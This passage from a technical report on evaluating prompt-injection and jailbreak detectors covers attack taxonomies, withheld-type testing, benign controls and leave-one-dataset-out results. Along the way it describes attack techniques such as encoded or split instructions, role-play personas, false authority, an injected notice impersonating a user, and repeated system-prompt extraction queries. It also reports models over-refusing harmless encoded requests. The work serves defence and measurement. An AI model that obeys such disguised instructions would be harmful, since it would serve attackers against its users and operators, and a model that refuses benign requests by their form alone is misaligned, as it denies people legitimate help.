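| Hong and colleagues | Decomposition | Other ways of dividing a request into harmless-looking parts |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Obfuscation | Encodings, translation, rewording, meaningless strings |

Withholding this attack's category from training would therefore create a different test under each of the three taxonomies. Under the third, the detector would train on no disguised text, while under the other two it would still train on encoded attacks.

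Taxonomies also disagree about encodings. NIST lists base64 as a special encoding and ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, as a character transformation. Hong and colleagues put both in one category, along with translation. An evaluator who withholds NIST's special encodings from training removes base64 but leaves ROT13.

The top level of NIST's taxonomy groups attacks by the attacker's goal, which makes it a poor basis for splitting attacks into training and test sets. Some attack classes appear under several goals because the same technique can serve each of them. If an evaluator holds out the privacy attacks, the same techniques may remain in the training set under misuse.

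Attacks in the same category can also behave differently. Hong and colleagues ran attacks against six undefended models that they could reach only through a public interface. Within their group of prompt transformations, average success ranged from 9.0% for a translation attack to 56.3% for CodeChameleon, which hides the request in code. Against defended models, leaving out CodeChameleon turned the group's lead of 2.3 percentage points into a deficit of 1.7 points. These figures measure harmful answers rather than missed detections, but a detector's average over a category can depend just as heavily on one attack.

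### Prompts that combine techniques

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a proposed minimum standard for testing models, describes a typical jailbreak as combining several techniques. In Damianakis and Psounis's main sample of 4,663 prompt injection templates, the median template combined three techniques from two classes, and only 38.3% used techniques from a single class.

One of Damianakis and Psounis's examples comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. The attack text sits inside a tag that makes it look like a notice to the model. It is written as if it came from the user, Emma Johnson, and contains an instruction to do something else before the task she gave the model. Damianakis and Psounis give the attack three labels: structural spoofing for the tag, social engineering for the false identity, and instruction manipulation for the added step.

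If an evaluator labels this prompt only as structural spoofing and then withholds social engineering, the detector will still train on a false claim of identity. It is safer to remove every prompt that has the withheld label, even if it also has other labels. For some classes, though, this rule would remove too much of the training data. Instruction manipulation, for example, appears in at least 1,633 of the 4,663 templates.

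The strict rule also leaves some material in the test that resembles the training data. Only 4 of the 252 templates with obfuscation used obfuscation alone, and most of the others also included a direct instruction. A detector might catch an encoded attack because it follows a plain instruction such as "decode this and obey it", without having learned anything about encodings. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the detector's scores on the same encoded text with different introductions, including harmless ones.

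Some test prompts will combine techniques that appeared separately in the detector's training data. Testing on these prompts is legitimate, but they are easier to detect than prompts that use a technique absent from training. Similarly, iris detectors trained on prints and displays easily detected the attacks that combined the two. The evaluator should report results for combined techniques separately from results for absent ones.

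### Coarse and fine groupings

An evaluator who classifies attacks by technique must still decide how finely to divide them. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) arranges jailbreaks in three levels, with seven broad families at the top. Damianakis and Psounis use 6 classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Biometrics has no natural limit on how finely attacks can be divided, because small changes in a recipe can define a new species of attack, as ISO/IEC note.

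How finely an evaluator divides attacks into types can change the result a great deal. Suppose an evaluator has 60 attacks, ten of each of six types, and the types fall into three groups of two. The evaluator can withhold one type at a time (the fine test) or both types in a group together (the coarse test).

| Group | Type | Missed in fine test | Missed in coarse test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Base64 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
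| Encoding | ROT13 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Role-play | Pirate | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Role-play | Unfiltered AI | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False authority | Administrator | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False authority | Employer | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| **All** | | **12 of 60 (20%)** | **33 of 60 (55%)** |

Both tests use the same prompts and training method. In the fine test, the detector learns to catch base64 attacks from ROT13 attacks, and vice versa. Its main weakness looks like false authority in the fine test but is clearly encodings in the coarse one.

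The coarse test also leaves 40 attacks to train on instead of 50, which could account for some of the extra misses. An evaluator can check this by removing ten attacks at random from the fine test's training set. The amount of training data mattered little in Akhi's experiments, where a detector trained on a quarter of the prompts did about as well as one trained on all of them.

Akhi's results also include a real case of this effect. A detector trained without encoded attacks caught 18.2% of them. Akhi then added 24 training examples, some of them split prompts and the rest encoded prompts that used only two of the five encodings. The new detector caught every test attack that used the other encodings and different introductory phrases. An evaluator who counts each encoding as a separate type could call those encodings unseen and report perfect detection, whereas one who counts encoding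 as a single type would report the first detector's 18.2%.

But the detector with the extra examples also wrongly flagged about nine in ten prompts in a separate set of harmless encoded prompts. It had apparently learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of attack, which would explain why the improvement generalized so well.

Fine labels are also harder to apply consistently. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label their templates, and the first author labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's labels. Agreement was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two people who had not designed the taxonomy might well agree less. Labelling errors can spoil a test by leaving withheld attacks in the training data, and Akhi's 24 examples show that a small number of these may be enough.

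How broadly to group attacks into types depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A developer who expects attackers to try new encodings can withhold one encoding at a time. To support a claim about new methods of disguise, the evaluator needs to withhold all encodings together, and probably splitting and translation too. Running both tests shows how much the detector relies on having seen attacks similar to the withheld type. The evaluator should choose the groupings before seeing any results, since it would otherwise be easy to pick the one that makes the detector look best.

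### Unseen by whom?

A withheld attack type may still be familiar to a downloaded detector, most directly from the detector's own training data. ProtectAI v2, a published detector built on the same base model as Akhi's, caught all 300 of Akhi's encoded attacks. Akhi thinks ProtectAI v2's training data probably covered more attack types. That is plausible, but ProtectAI v2 also flagged 44 of 50 harmless encoded prompts, so it may simply flag strange-looking text. We can't tell from its score on the attacks alone whether encodings were new to it.

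Developers may also have used the withheld type to set a detector's threshold, or to choose between versions of it, as Liu and colleagues did with Funny Eye.

The designers' knowledge of attack types is harder to remove. A language model used as a detector can benefit from such knowledge too. According to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), an earlier study raised GPT-5's detection of jailbreaks from 65.9% to 78.0% by adding a taxonomy of attacks to its prompt. Damianakis and Psounis have published a worked example of every technique they list. If an evaluator takes an attack type from a public taxonomy, it can therefore be unseen, but the designers could still have known about it.

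Pretraining also raises the same doubt here that it raised about face detectors built on CLIP. A base model's training text may include attack prompts, articles explaining them, or ordinary uses of base64 and foreign languages. Learning to decode base64 is different from learning that attackers use it, but either could help the detector.

An evaluator can seldom rule out that the base model saw the attack type in training. NIST notes that few developers of foundation models, the large general models that others build on, publish key details of their data sources. It also cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. Even a published dataset may be only a list of links to other people's servers, where the content can change. A search for exact prompts would find copies but could miss paraphrases and descriptions of the technique. Retraining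 the base model without the attack type would remove the doubt, but few evaluators could afford it.

Failures are easier to interpret than successes because a detector's base model may have already read about an attack type. Akhi's detector missed most encoded attacks, so anything its base model had read about encodings wasn't enough to catch them. If it had caught them all, the reason could have been a general ability to spot attacks or earlier exposure to encodings.

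An evaluator can at least say which kinds of exposure they excluded and which they could not check.

| Source of exposure | What the evaluator can check | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's training data | Search for the withheld type, remove it and retrain | Search method and number of examples removed |
| Threshold and model selection | Search the validation data in the same way | Which attack types influenced each choice |
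| Designers' knowledge | Ask the designers before the test which types they prepared for | Their answers and the date |
| Base model's pretraining | Compare the end date of its data with the attack's first known publication | Model version, both dates, and any gaps in the record |

For most current detectors, it will be accurate to describe a withheld attack type as "absent from fine-tuning and threshold data, pretraining exposure unknown". This wording is clumsier than "unseen", but it lets readers distinguish a detector that an evaluator retrained without the type from one that the evaluator only downloaded and tested.

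## Withholding attack types from a prompt attack detector

Once the evaluator has settled the list of attack types, they train the detector without one type, test it on that type, and repeat for the others, much as with faces in SiW-M. Text needs extra precautions because it is easy to copy and vary. Two prompts of different types can share a template, a request or a source document, and a detector may catch a withheld attack by recognising the shared part rather than the attack itself.

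### The procedure

1. Fix the list of attack types before training anything, along with the rule for prompts that combine several. Decide now which related types to withhold together in a second, harder test.
2. Assign every template, request and source document to either training or testing. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, kept every paraphrase and disguised version of a prompt in the same part of the data as the original.
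3. Remove near-duplicates that remain on both sides. Decoding the text, putting it in lower case and ignoring punctuation will expose copies that an exact search would miss. Search the training data for unlabelled examples of the withheld type as well.
4. Divide the benign prompts among training, validation and test data, again by source document. Write some benign prompts in the form of each attack type, such as harmless encoded requests, and use them only for testing while that type is withheld.
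5. Train the detector on every attack type but one, and keep the withheld type out of the validation data too. Repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices, such as the order of the examples.
6. Set the threshold on the validation data and freeze it.
7. Run the detector on the withheld type, on new examples of the familiar types, on ordinary benign prompts, and on benign prompts in the withheld form.
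8. Return the type to the training data, withhold the next one and go back to step 5, until every type has had its turn.
9. Report the APCER for each type and point out the worst. Give the number of prompts behind each figure, the BPCER of each run and the variation between seeds.

Steps 2 and 3 still matter even though the withheld type is missing from training. Copies of familiar attacks in both training and test data make the familiar types look too easy, which exaggerates the drop on the withheld one. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) acknowledge this weakness in *Escalate or Close*, their study of detectors for attacks on websites. They split the attacks by exact text, so differently encoded versions of the same attack could end up in both sets.

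Their study also has a good way of showing that withholding a type causes the misses. One detector was ModernBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on web attacks. When they withheld path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files that a website should not serve, ModernBERT caught 55.4% of these attacks on average, with a threshold that let it flag about 5% of benign traffic. When path traversal was in the training data, it caught 99.8% of the same requests. The rotation provides this comparison with little extra work, because each type is in the training data in every run but one. The evaluator only has to reserve some test prompts of every type.

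Repeated training matters more here than in an ordinary test because a detector's score on a withheld attack type can vary widely between runs. Over ten training runs with the same data and settings, ModernBERT caught between 50% and 81% of the withheld path traversal attacks, although every run caught at least 98.4% of the familiar attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, one model caught 88.2% of a withheld botnet family with one seed and none of it with the other four.

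*Reflex-Guard* (2026) illustrates why the threshold has to stay frozen. Its detector missed all 60 structured prompts from the attack tool DrAttack at the default threshold of 0.25. When its developers lowered the threshold to 0.03, it caught all 60 and raised no false alarms on 2,000 benign prompts. The scores clearly separated the two groups, but the detector's APCER for this type is still 100% because it missed every attack as configured. A developer who set the threshold from benign prompts alone, to allow a fixed share of false alarms, might have ended up near 0.03. That result would be fair if the developer had chosen the method before seeing the DrAttack scores.

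### Defenses other than trained detectors

If developers fine-tune a model to resist attacks, the fine-tuning examples have to exclude the withheld type. Such a model usually has no threshold to freeze. The tester counts successful attacks instead of missed ones, and replaces the false-alarm rate with the share of benign tasks that the model refuses or gets wrong.

*ToolHazard* (2026) fine-tuned a model on three strategies for indirect prompt injection and tested it on three others. It compared this model with the original model, a version fine-tuned without any attacks, and a version trained on all six strategies. The original model shows whether the withheld attacks work before any fine-tuning. The attack-free version shows whether fine-tuning helps as much without attack examples, and the six-strategy version shows how much withholding three strategies weakened the defense. Training on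 three strategies worked nearly as well as training on all six, but *ToolHazard* tried only one of the 20 ways to choose three strategies from six.

*TRACER* (2026) covers another model fine-tuned against indirect injection. Its test data has new tasks, templates and paraphrases, but the attack families are deliberately the same as in training. The paper therefore claims resistance only to known attacks and their close relatives, which is the most such a test can support.

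Some defenses use no training set of the operator's own, such as fixed rules or a general-purpose model that is asked whether each prompt is an attack. The operator then has no training examples to withhold and no reason to rotate the withheld attack type. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested two commercial models, Jev and Clef, in this way. Because the threshold depended only on benign traffic, the models made the same decisions whichever attack family was nominally withheld. Each model flagged at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family.

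Those error rates by type are useful, but they don't show how the models handle unseen types, because neither company fully documents its training data. An evaluator can still keep the withheld type out of any examples in the model's instructions and out of the data used to set the threshold. The evaluator also needs to settle the wording of the question before seeing results on that type, since someone who has seen the failures can reword the question to fix them. Kisielewicz and colleagues wrote their questions before any test run and didn't change them afterward.

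### A test with three types withheld

Akhi followed most of this procedure for prompt injection but left out the rotation. The dataset has 5,441 synthetic prompts, 2,813 of them malicious. Most of the prompts imitate those of an application that gives a model a task and a document. Akhi built these from 12 task templates, 48 short documents and a set of inserted instructions, some malicious and some harmless. The test set uses documents, attack lines and harmless instructions that do not appear in training.

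Akhi withheld three of the nine attack types at once: encoded attacks, prompts that split an instruction into parts, and attacks in other languages. Akhi then fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, on the other six. The resulting detector's accuracy was 100% on the random split described earlier and averaged 75.5% on the test set, where 488 of the 811 attacks belonged to withheld types.

The test set has new wording as well as new attack types, so either could explain the gap of almost 25 percentage points. Akhi's results by category show that the gap came mostly from the new types. In a second set of three runs, which averaged 75.3% accuracy, the detector caught every newly worded attack of the two familiar types in the test set. Misses on the withheld types made up about nine in ten of its errors. The rest were false alarms on documents containing an instruction for a human reader,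 such as a request to correct a due date.

The detector's 75.5% accuracy is also only 9.5 points higher than that of a rule that flags every prompt, which is right 66.0% of the time because about two-thirds of the test prompts are attacks. That rule also scores higher than the detector on F1 (79.5% to 77.9%), which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks.

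Akhi then checked whether more data or a larger model would help.

| Change | Accuracy (mean of three seeds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the training data | 76.2% | 2.1 points |
| Half of the training data | 72.0% | 2.3 points |
| All of the training data | 75.5% | 3.3 points |
| Smallest model | 80.4% | 10.2 points |
| Middle-sized model | 73.2% | 10.9 points |
| Largest model | 75.5% | 3.3 points |

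Neither changing the model size nor adding data made a consistent difference. With three seeds and so much variation among the smaller models, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of model size. The data experiment is more convincing, but all the prompts come from the same limited set of templates. It suggests that adding prompts from those templates does not help, and leaves open whether a wider variety of attacks would.

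### Error rates by type

The next table converts Akhi's category results into APCER and BPCER, and adds results for three published detectors that Akhi ran on the same test set without retraining. ProtectAI v1 and v2 come from one company and the deepset detector from another. All three are built on the same base model as Akhi's detector.

| Test prompts | Number | Fine-tuned detector | ProtectAI v1 | ProtectAI v2 | deepset |
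|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded attacks (withheld) | 300 | 81.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Split prompts (withheld) | 180 | 11.9% | 39.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Other languages (withheld) | 8 | 25.0% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Attacks inside a document | 190 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Attacks after a document | 133 | 0.0% | 51.1% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| **All attacks, pooled** | 811 | 33.1% | 29.3% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
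| **BPCER** | 418 | 8.3% | 5.0% | 2.6% | 79.4% |

The fine-tuned detector missed about 245 of the 300 encoded attacks (an APCER of 81.8%), about 21 of the split prompts and about 2 of the attacks in the other languages. In total, it missed about 269 of 811 attacks, or 33.1%. If the test set had included only 100 encoded attacks, the pooled error would have been about 17%, while the APCER for the worst attack type would have stayed at 81.8%.

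ProtectAI v1 has a pooled error of 29.3%, about the same as the fine-tuned detector, but it makes very different errors, which the pooled figures don't show. It misses about half of the plainly worded attacks in or after a document and almost none of the encoded ones. Running both detectors and blocking whatever either one flags might work better than either alone, though it would raise more false alarms.

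The eight attacks in other languages are too few to judge a detector on, because each extra miss raises the APCER by 12.5 percentage points. Akhi treats these results as indicative only, and they should not be used to determine which attack type a detector handles worst.

ProtectAI v2 looks best overall, with about 21% on its worst attack type and a BPCER under 3%. But the published detectors may have been trained on any of these types, so "withheld" applies only to Akhi's own detector. Akhi's detector also has a slight advantage, because it was trained on attacks from the same generator as the two familiar types in the test set. The comparison is therefore useful for choosing a detector for prompts like these, but not for determining which training method works better on unseen types.

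Training data can overlap with test data even when developers evaluate their own detector. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its model was trained on part of a Russian prompt injection test set. The model caught 99.9% of the attacks in that set, but the developers warn that this is not an independent estimate of how it generalizes. They also found a contaminated category in another test set, on which the model scored 99.6%. Removing that category lowered the share of attacks caught from 80.6% to 78.4%.

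The deepset detector caught all 811 attacks but flagged 332 of the 418 benign prompts, including all 322 that contained a quoted document. It flagged only 2 of the 68 ordinary questions. It seems to react to the quoted document itself, and if so, its APCER of 0% on attacks in and after documents does not show that it recognised the attacks. Its accuracy was 73.0%, close to the fine-tuned detector's 75.5%, but the fine-tuned detector fails by missing attacks rather than by flagging benign prompts.

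### What 24 examples taught the detector

Akhi later added 24 examples to the training data, 15 encoded prompts and 9 split ones. This raised accuracy on the remaining 456 prompts of these types and the 418 benign prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%. Adding 48 or 120 examples instead did not raise accuracy further.

The benign half of this test, however, contained no encoded or split prompts, so Akhi wrote another 200 prompts, half malicious and half harmless, using encodings and ways of splitting that don't appear in the main dataset. The results below are averages over three seeds.

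| Prompts (50 of each) | Flagged without the examples | Flagged with the 24 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, encoded | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Harmless, encoded | 8.0% | 90.7% |
| Malicious, split | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Harmless, split | 23.3% | 64.7% |

After the extra training, the detector's accuracy on harmless encoded prompts fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The gap between the shares of malicious and harmless prompts it flagged shrank from 15 percentage points to 5 for encoded prompts, and from 73 to 35 for split prompts. By this measure, the training made the detector worse at telling attacks from harmless prompts in the same form. Akhi attributes this to the training data, which contained malicious encoded and split prompts but no harmless ones, so the detector could classify them correctly by form alone.

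The detector flagged 91% of the harmless encoded prompts, but the usual BPCER, measured on ordinary benign prompts, would not have shown this. The detector was 96.5% accurate on 874 prompts, so it made about 31 errors. Even if all of them were false alarms, it would have flagged only about 7% of the 418 ordinary benign prompts.

The detection rate for a withheld type should therefore be reported with the share of benign prompts in the same form that the detector flags. If the two rates are close, the detector is reacting to the form. Before the detector was trained on any split attacks, it flagged 96.0% of malicious split prompts and 23.3% of harmless ones, so something it had learned carried over to the split form. This may be because splitting leaves most of the words readable.

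An operator may reasonably decide to block all encoded text on the grounds that this harms few legitimate users. But a simple rule could enforce that policy, so a trained detector that blocks all encoded text has not been shown to recognise malicious intent. The same reasoning fails for other attack types, above all languages, because flagging a language blocks everyone who writes in it.

### Building benign controls

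The simplest control replaces only the malicious part of an attack. Kisielewicz and colleagues did this for 62 web requests, substituting a legitimate value such as a search term or a file name. After training on attacks from earlier years, ModernBERT caught 99% of recent attacks but also flagged 89% of these harmless versions. Without that extra training, it flagged 2% of them. A simpler classifier with no access to the submitted values still flagged 93% of the recent attacks. Much of the apparent ability to detect new attacks came from recognising what requests from a security scanner look like.

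Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, ran a similar control on models that are supposed to refuse harmful requests. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, and replaced ordinary letters with look-alike characters. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the harmful requests and 99% of the harmless ones, compared with 92% and 10% in plain text. With the look-alike characters, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. On a test with only harmful requests, Llama would have scored slightly higher than Qwen, although it no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

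The researchers also tested whether the characters themselves caused the refusals. The disguised requests came inside a template announcing that the text was encoded, so the researchers put readable requests into the same template. Llama refused 83% of the harmless ones, so the template caused most of its refusals. For Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the characters were responsible. An evaluator who withholds encoded attacks therefore needs both harmless encoded prompts and harmless plain prompts inside the attack's template.

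Some attack types have no benign counterpart. Kisielewicz and colleagues could not make one for most attempts to bypass a login, because the request itself is the attack. A prompt that simply orders a model to abandon its rules presents the same problem. The closest substitute is benign text that quotes or discusses such orders, but it is easier for a detector to distinguish from an attack than a true counterpart would be, so it is a weaker control.

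Even careful evaluations still commonly leave out the benign half. The disguised set in Shire and Kim's benchmark contains 405 attacks and no benign prompts, so a detector that flags all disguised text would get a perfect score on it. Their other test sets do measure false alarms, but not on disguised text.

### Withheld types that resemble the rest

AdvGuard, the system prompt leakage detector from *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, averaged 99.98% over four runs that each withheld a different attack family. Each run tested about 1,000 attack cases, so the detector missed roughly one attack in 4,000. Akhi's detector, by contrast, missed more than half of the attacks in its withheld types. AdvGuard could be a better detector, or its attack families could be more alike.

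AdvGuard works on a series of queries from one user. It links each query to the most similar earlier one. Once a group of linked queries is large enough, normally 30, a classifier receives the strength of each link and how the links connect, but none of the text. All four attack families generate long series of related queries, whether by paraphrasing, automated search or random mutation, so a family with entirely new wording may look just like the others to this classifier.

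The developers' own experiments support this explanation. Before the classifier runs, a statistical filter that was not trained on attacks picks out groups of queries with unusually high total similarity. With this filter as the last stage, AdvGuard caught every attack in three tests that mixed attacks with ordinary conversations. If the filter can do that, catching a withheld family does not require the classifier to have learned anything from the other three families.

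The result could still be valuable. If stealing a system prompt always took many similar queries, a detector that recognized such a series would catch new methods as well as old ones. The developers argue that extraction typically works this way, but they accept that a direct attack can succeed in a single turn and that very short sessions may escape early detection. Their test is good evidence that AdvGuard generalizes across repeated, similar attempts, but it provides little evidence about whether AdvGuard would catch a new method that needs only one query.

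Other experiments that withhold attack types in turn show the same influence of related types. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, withheld five types of jailbreak in turn. Three of the five involve claims of special powers or modes. When one of these was withheld, the other two stayed in training, and the detector missed between 0% and 4% of the withheld prompts. It missed 4% of role-play prompts and 8% of ethical appeals, the type least like the others. The 8% may be too low, because classifiers with an accuracy of a little over 80% had labelled most of the jailbreaks, and some ethical appeals could have stayed in the training data under another label. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, the only withheld family that every model detected was a distributed form of an attack that remained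 in training.

An evaluator can look for such resemblance directly by training the detector on a single type and testing it on each of the others. *BASIS* (2026) does this for six types of prompt injection, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal computations. Whichever type it was trained on, the probe ranked every attack of all six types above every clean prompt. The paper presents this as evidence that the probe generalizes, and it may be, but it also means that withholding one of these six types is an easy test, because training on any one of the other five would have been enough. It is far better to withhold a type that the others do not help the detector catch.

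If training on one of several types does help the detector catch the others, the evaluator can run the coarse test and withhold them as a group. The evaluator can also run the same test on a deliberately crude detector, such as one given only the length and layout of a prompt. Kisielewicz and colleagues found that a classifier that was never given the attack text could separate one public collection of web attacks from benign traffic perfectly, because every attack used the same request template. After they inserted the attacks into real requests, the classifier did no better than guessing. If a crude detector scores as well as the real one on a withheld type, the high score probably comes from something superficial that the types share.

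The most demanding test would use attacks that lack whatever the known families have in common. For AdvGuard, these would be attacks that succeed in one query or through a series of queries with little similarity in wording. With its analysis of linked queries switched off, AdvGuard caught 69% of attacks in one experiment but at least 95% in another that used different collections. The matching benign control would be people repeatedly rephrasing a harmless request, for instance while editing a letter. AdvGuard flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of benign queries in ordinary conversations but none in the rotation, so the rotation's benign prompts were probably easier to classify than those in actual use.

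## Withholding whole datasets or later attacks

When an evaluator withholds an attack type, other attacks from the same dataset usually stay in the training data. A detector may catch the withheld type because it has learned to recognise the dataset, not the attack. Fomin raises this concern about TaskTracker, an earlier detector whose developers withheld attack types but trained and tested within the same datasets.

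### Leave-one-dataset-out

In leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, the evaluator withholds everything from one source, attacks and benign prompts alike. For datasets D₁ to Dₖ, the result for dataset i is

LODO(i) = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here f₋ᵢ is the detector trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is the metric the evaluator computes on Dᵢ, such as accuracy or APCER.

1. Label every prompt with its source, and merge datasets that have a common origin. Fomin merged Gandalf, a small set of attempts to extract a password, into Mosscap, which uses the same system prompt.
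2. Remove prompts that appear in more than one dataset.
3. Withhold one dataset, train on the rest, and set the threshold without it.
4. Test on the withheld dataset. If it contains only attacks, the test gives an APCER but no BPCER, and if it contains only benign prompts, the reverse.
5. Repeat for every dataset and report each result separately.

The procedure comes from research on models that must work on data from new sources. Some developers of prompt attack detectors now use it as a check. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) includes it among ten diagnostics for a detector scored on 16 public benchmarks. The detector's main scores, however, come from cross-validation, which tests on each part of the shuffled data in turn after training on the rest, so every source also appears in training.

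### How much LODO lowers the scores

Fomin compared the two procedures on 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover jailbreaks, injections, attempts to extract secrets, plain harmful requests and benign prompts. Fomin's detectors were probes trained on the internal computations of four models.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
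| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

The AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of those figures must be slightly wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, held-out test data from the same sources gave an AUC of 0.997, which provided no more warning than cross-validation did.

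The LODO figures pool scores from all the withheld datasets, each scored by a different probe. The pooled AUC therefore compares attacks scored by one probe with benign prompts scored by another. Some of the gap may come from differences in the probes' score ranges rather than from a failure to separate attacks from benign prompts.

Results for individual datasets avoid this problem, and they vary widely. The next table shows the Llama-3.1-8B results, converted to error rates at a threshold of 0.5, for every dataset with only one kind of prompt.

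| Withheld dataset | Contents | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | APCER 57.2% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | APCER 44.2% |
| LLMail-Inject | Injections in emails | APCER 28.6% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | APCER 20.6% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | APCER 9.2% |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool output | APCER 1.1% |
| Enron | Company emails | BPCER 17.4% |
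| 10k Prompts | Varied requests | BPCER 7.6% |
| SoftAge | Varied requests | BPCER 4.9% |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | BPCER 2.0% |
| Dolly | Instructions | BPCER 0.4% |

A good result on one model does not carry over to another. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none. The probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B caught 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on which layer it read.

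### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, using the model's internal computations. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets. Merging Gandalf and Mosscap leaves 17 datasets, of which six contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts, so the source alone determines the label in those 11. Based on the datasets' sizes and label proportions, always guessing the more common label in a prompt's dataset would be right about 90% of the time. The Llama-3.1-8B probe was right 81.8% of the time under LODO.

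Single-label datasets explain only part of the drop. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets that contain both attacks and benign prompts. On Jayavibhav, which is half attacks, accuracy fell from 94.5% on reserved test prompts to 69.1% when the whole dataset was left out of training.

Fomin looked for the shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal computations into many simpler features. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its weight in the classifier fell by more than half or changed sign when some dataset was left out. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts. But deleting all 14 changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, since other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

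Seven standard fixes also failed to close the gap. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing attacks with benign prompts, and penalising the classifier for learning anything that identified the dataset. The fixes changed overall LODO accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Fomin tuned them reasonably but not exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

Removing the 16 directions in the model's internal computations that best identified the dataset caused the largest loss. Accuracy fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, though it rose by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Information about a prompt's source seems to overlap with information about whether it is an attack, which would make it hard to remove one and keep the other.

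### Comparison with production guardrails

Fomin also tested two detectors from Meta, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, and asked Llama-3.1-8B itself to judge each prompt. The table compares each with the Llama-3.1-8B probe at the same false-alarm rate. The probe was never trained on the dataset under test.

| Detector | BPCER | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | Extraction attempts caught |
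|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| LlamaGuard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

At matched false-alarm rates, the probe caught more indirect injections than LlamaGuard and the judge, but PromptGuard 2 caught almost twice as many as the probe at a 0.4% false-alarm rate. Fomin's summary is therefore only partly right that the probe leads on indirect injection. PromptGuard 2's 100% on extraction also needs some caution, because every Mosscap prompt contains the same system prompt about a secret password and the dataset has no benign prompts with that text. The detector could be reacting to the system prompt rather than to the attack.

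Two published detectors that Akhi had tested did poorly on the same benchmark. ProtectAI v2, which had done best on Akhi's prompts, caught only 8% of the benchmark's indirect injections. The deepset detector again caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts.

Fomin acknowledges that LODO results depend on which datasets the benchmark includes. If the datasets share methods, LODO overstates how well a detector handles new sources. The benchmark's duplicates have a similar effect. About a tenth of the prompts, all benign, had exact copies in another dataset, so under LODO some benign test prompts were probably also in the training data.

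### Training on a single dataset

LODO still lets a detector learn from many sources. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) ran a harder test in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, training on one of four datasets and testing on the other three. They compared three detectors on five language models.

Two of the detectors use attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of its input. A model has many attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights. Attention Tracker flags a prompt when selected heads put less weight on the user's instruction and more on the accompanying data. Kawasaki and Lee's own detector, AttnDA, uses every head but relies more on those that best separated attacks from benign prompts in training. The third detector is a classifier much like Fomin's probes.

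| Detector | Mean AUC, same dataset | Mean AUC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| AttnDA | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Classifier on internal computations | 0.94 | 0.58 |

The detector that did best on familiar data did worst on unfamiliar data, where it was only slightly better than guessing. Similar probes reached 0.83 to 0.92 in Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) tests, so training on many sources probably helps a great deal, although the two studies also used different models and prompts.

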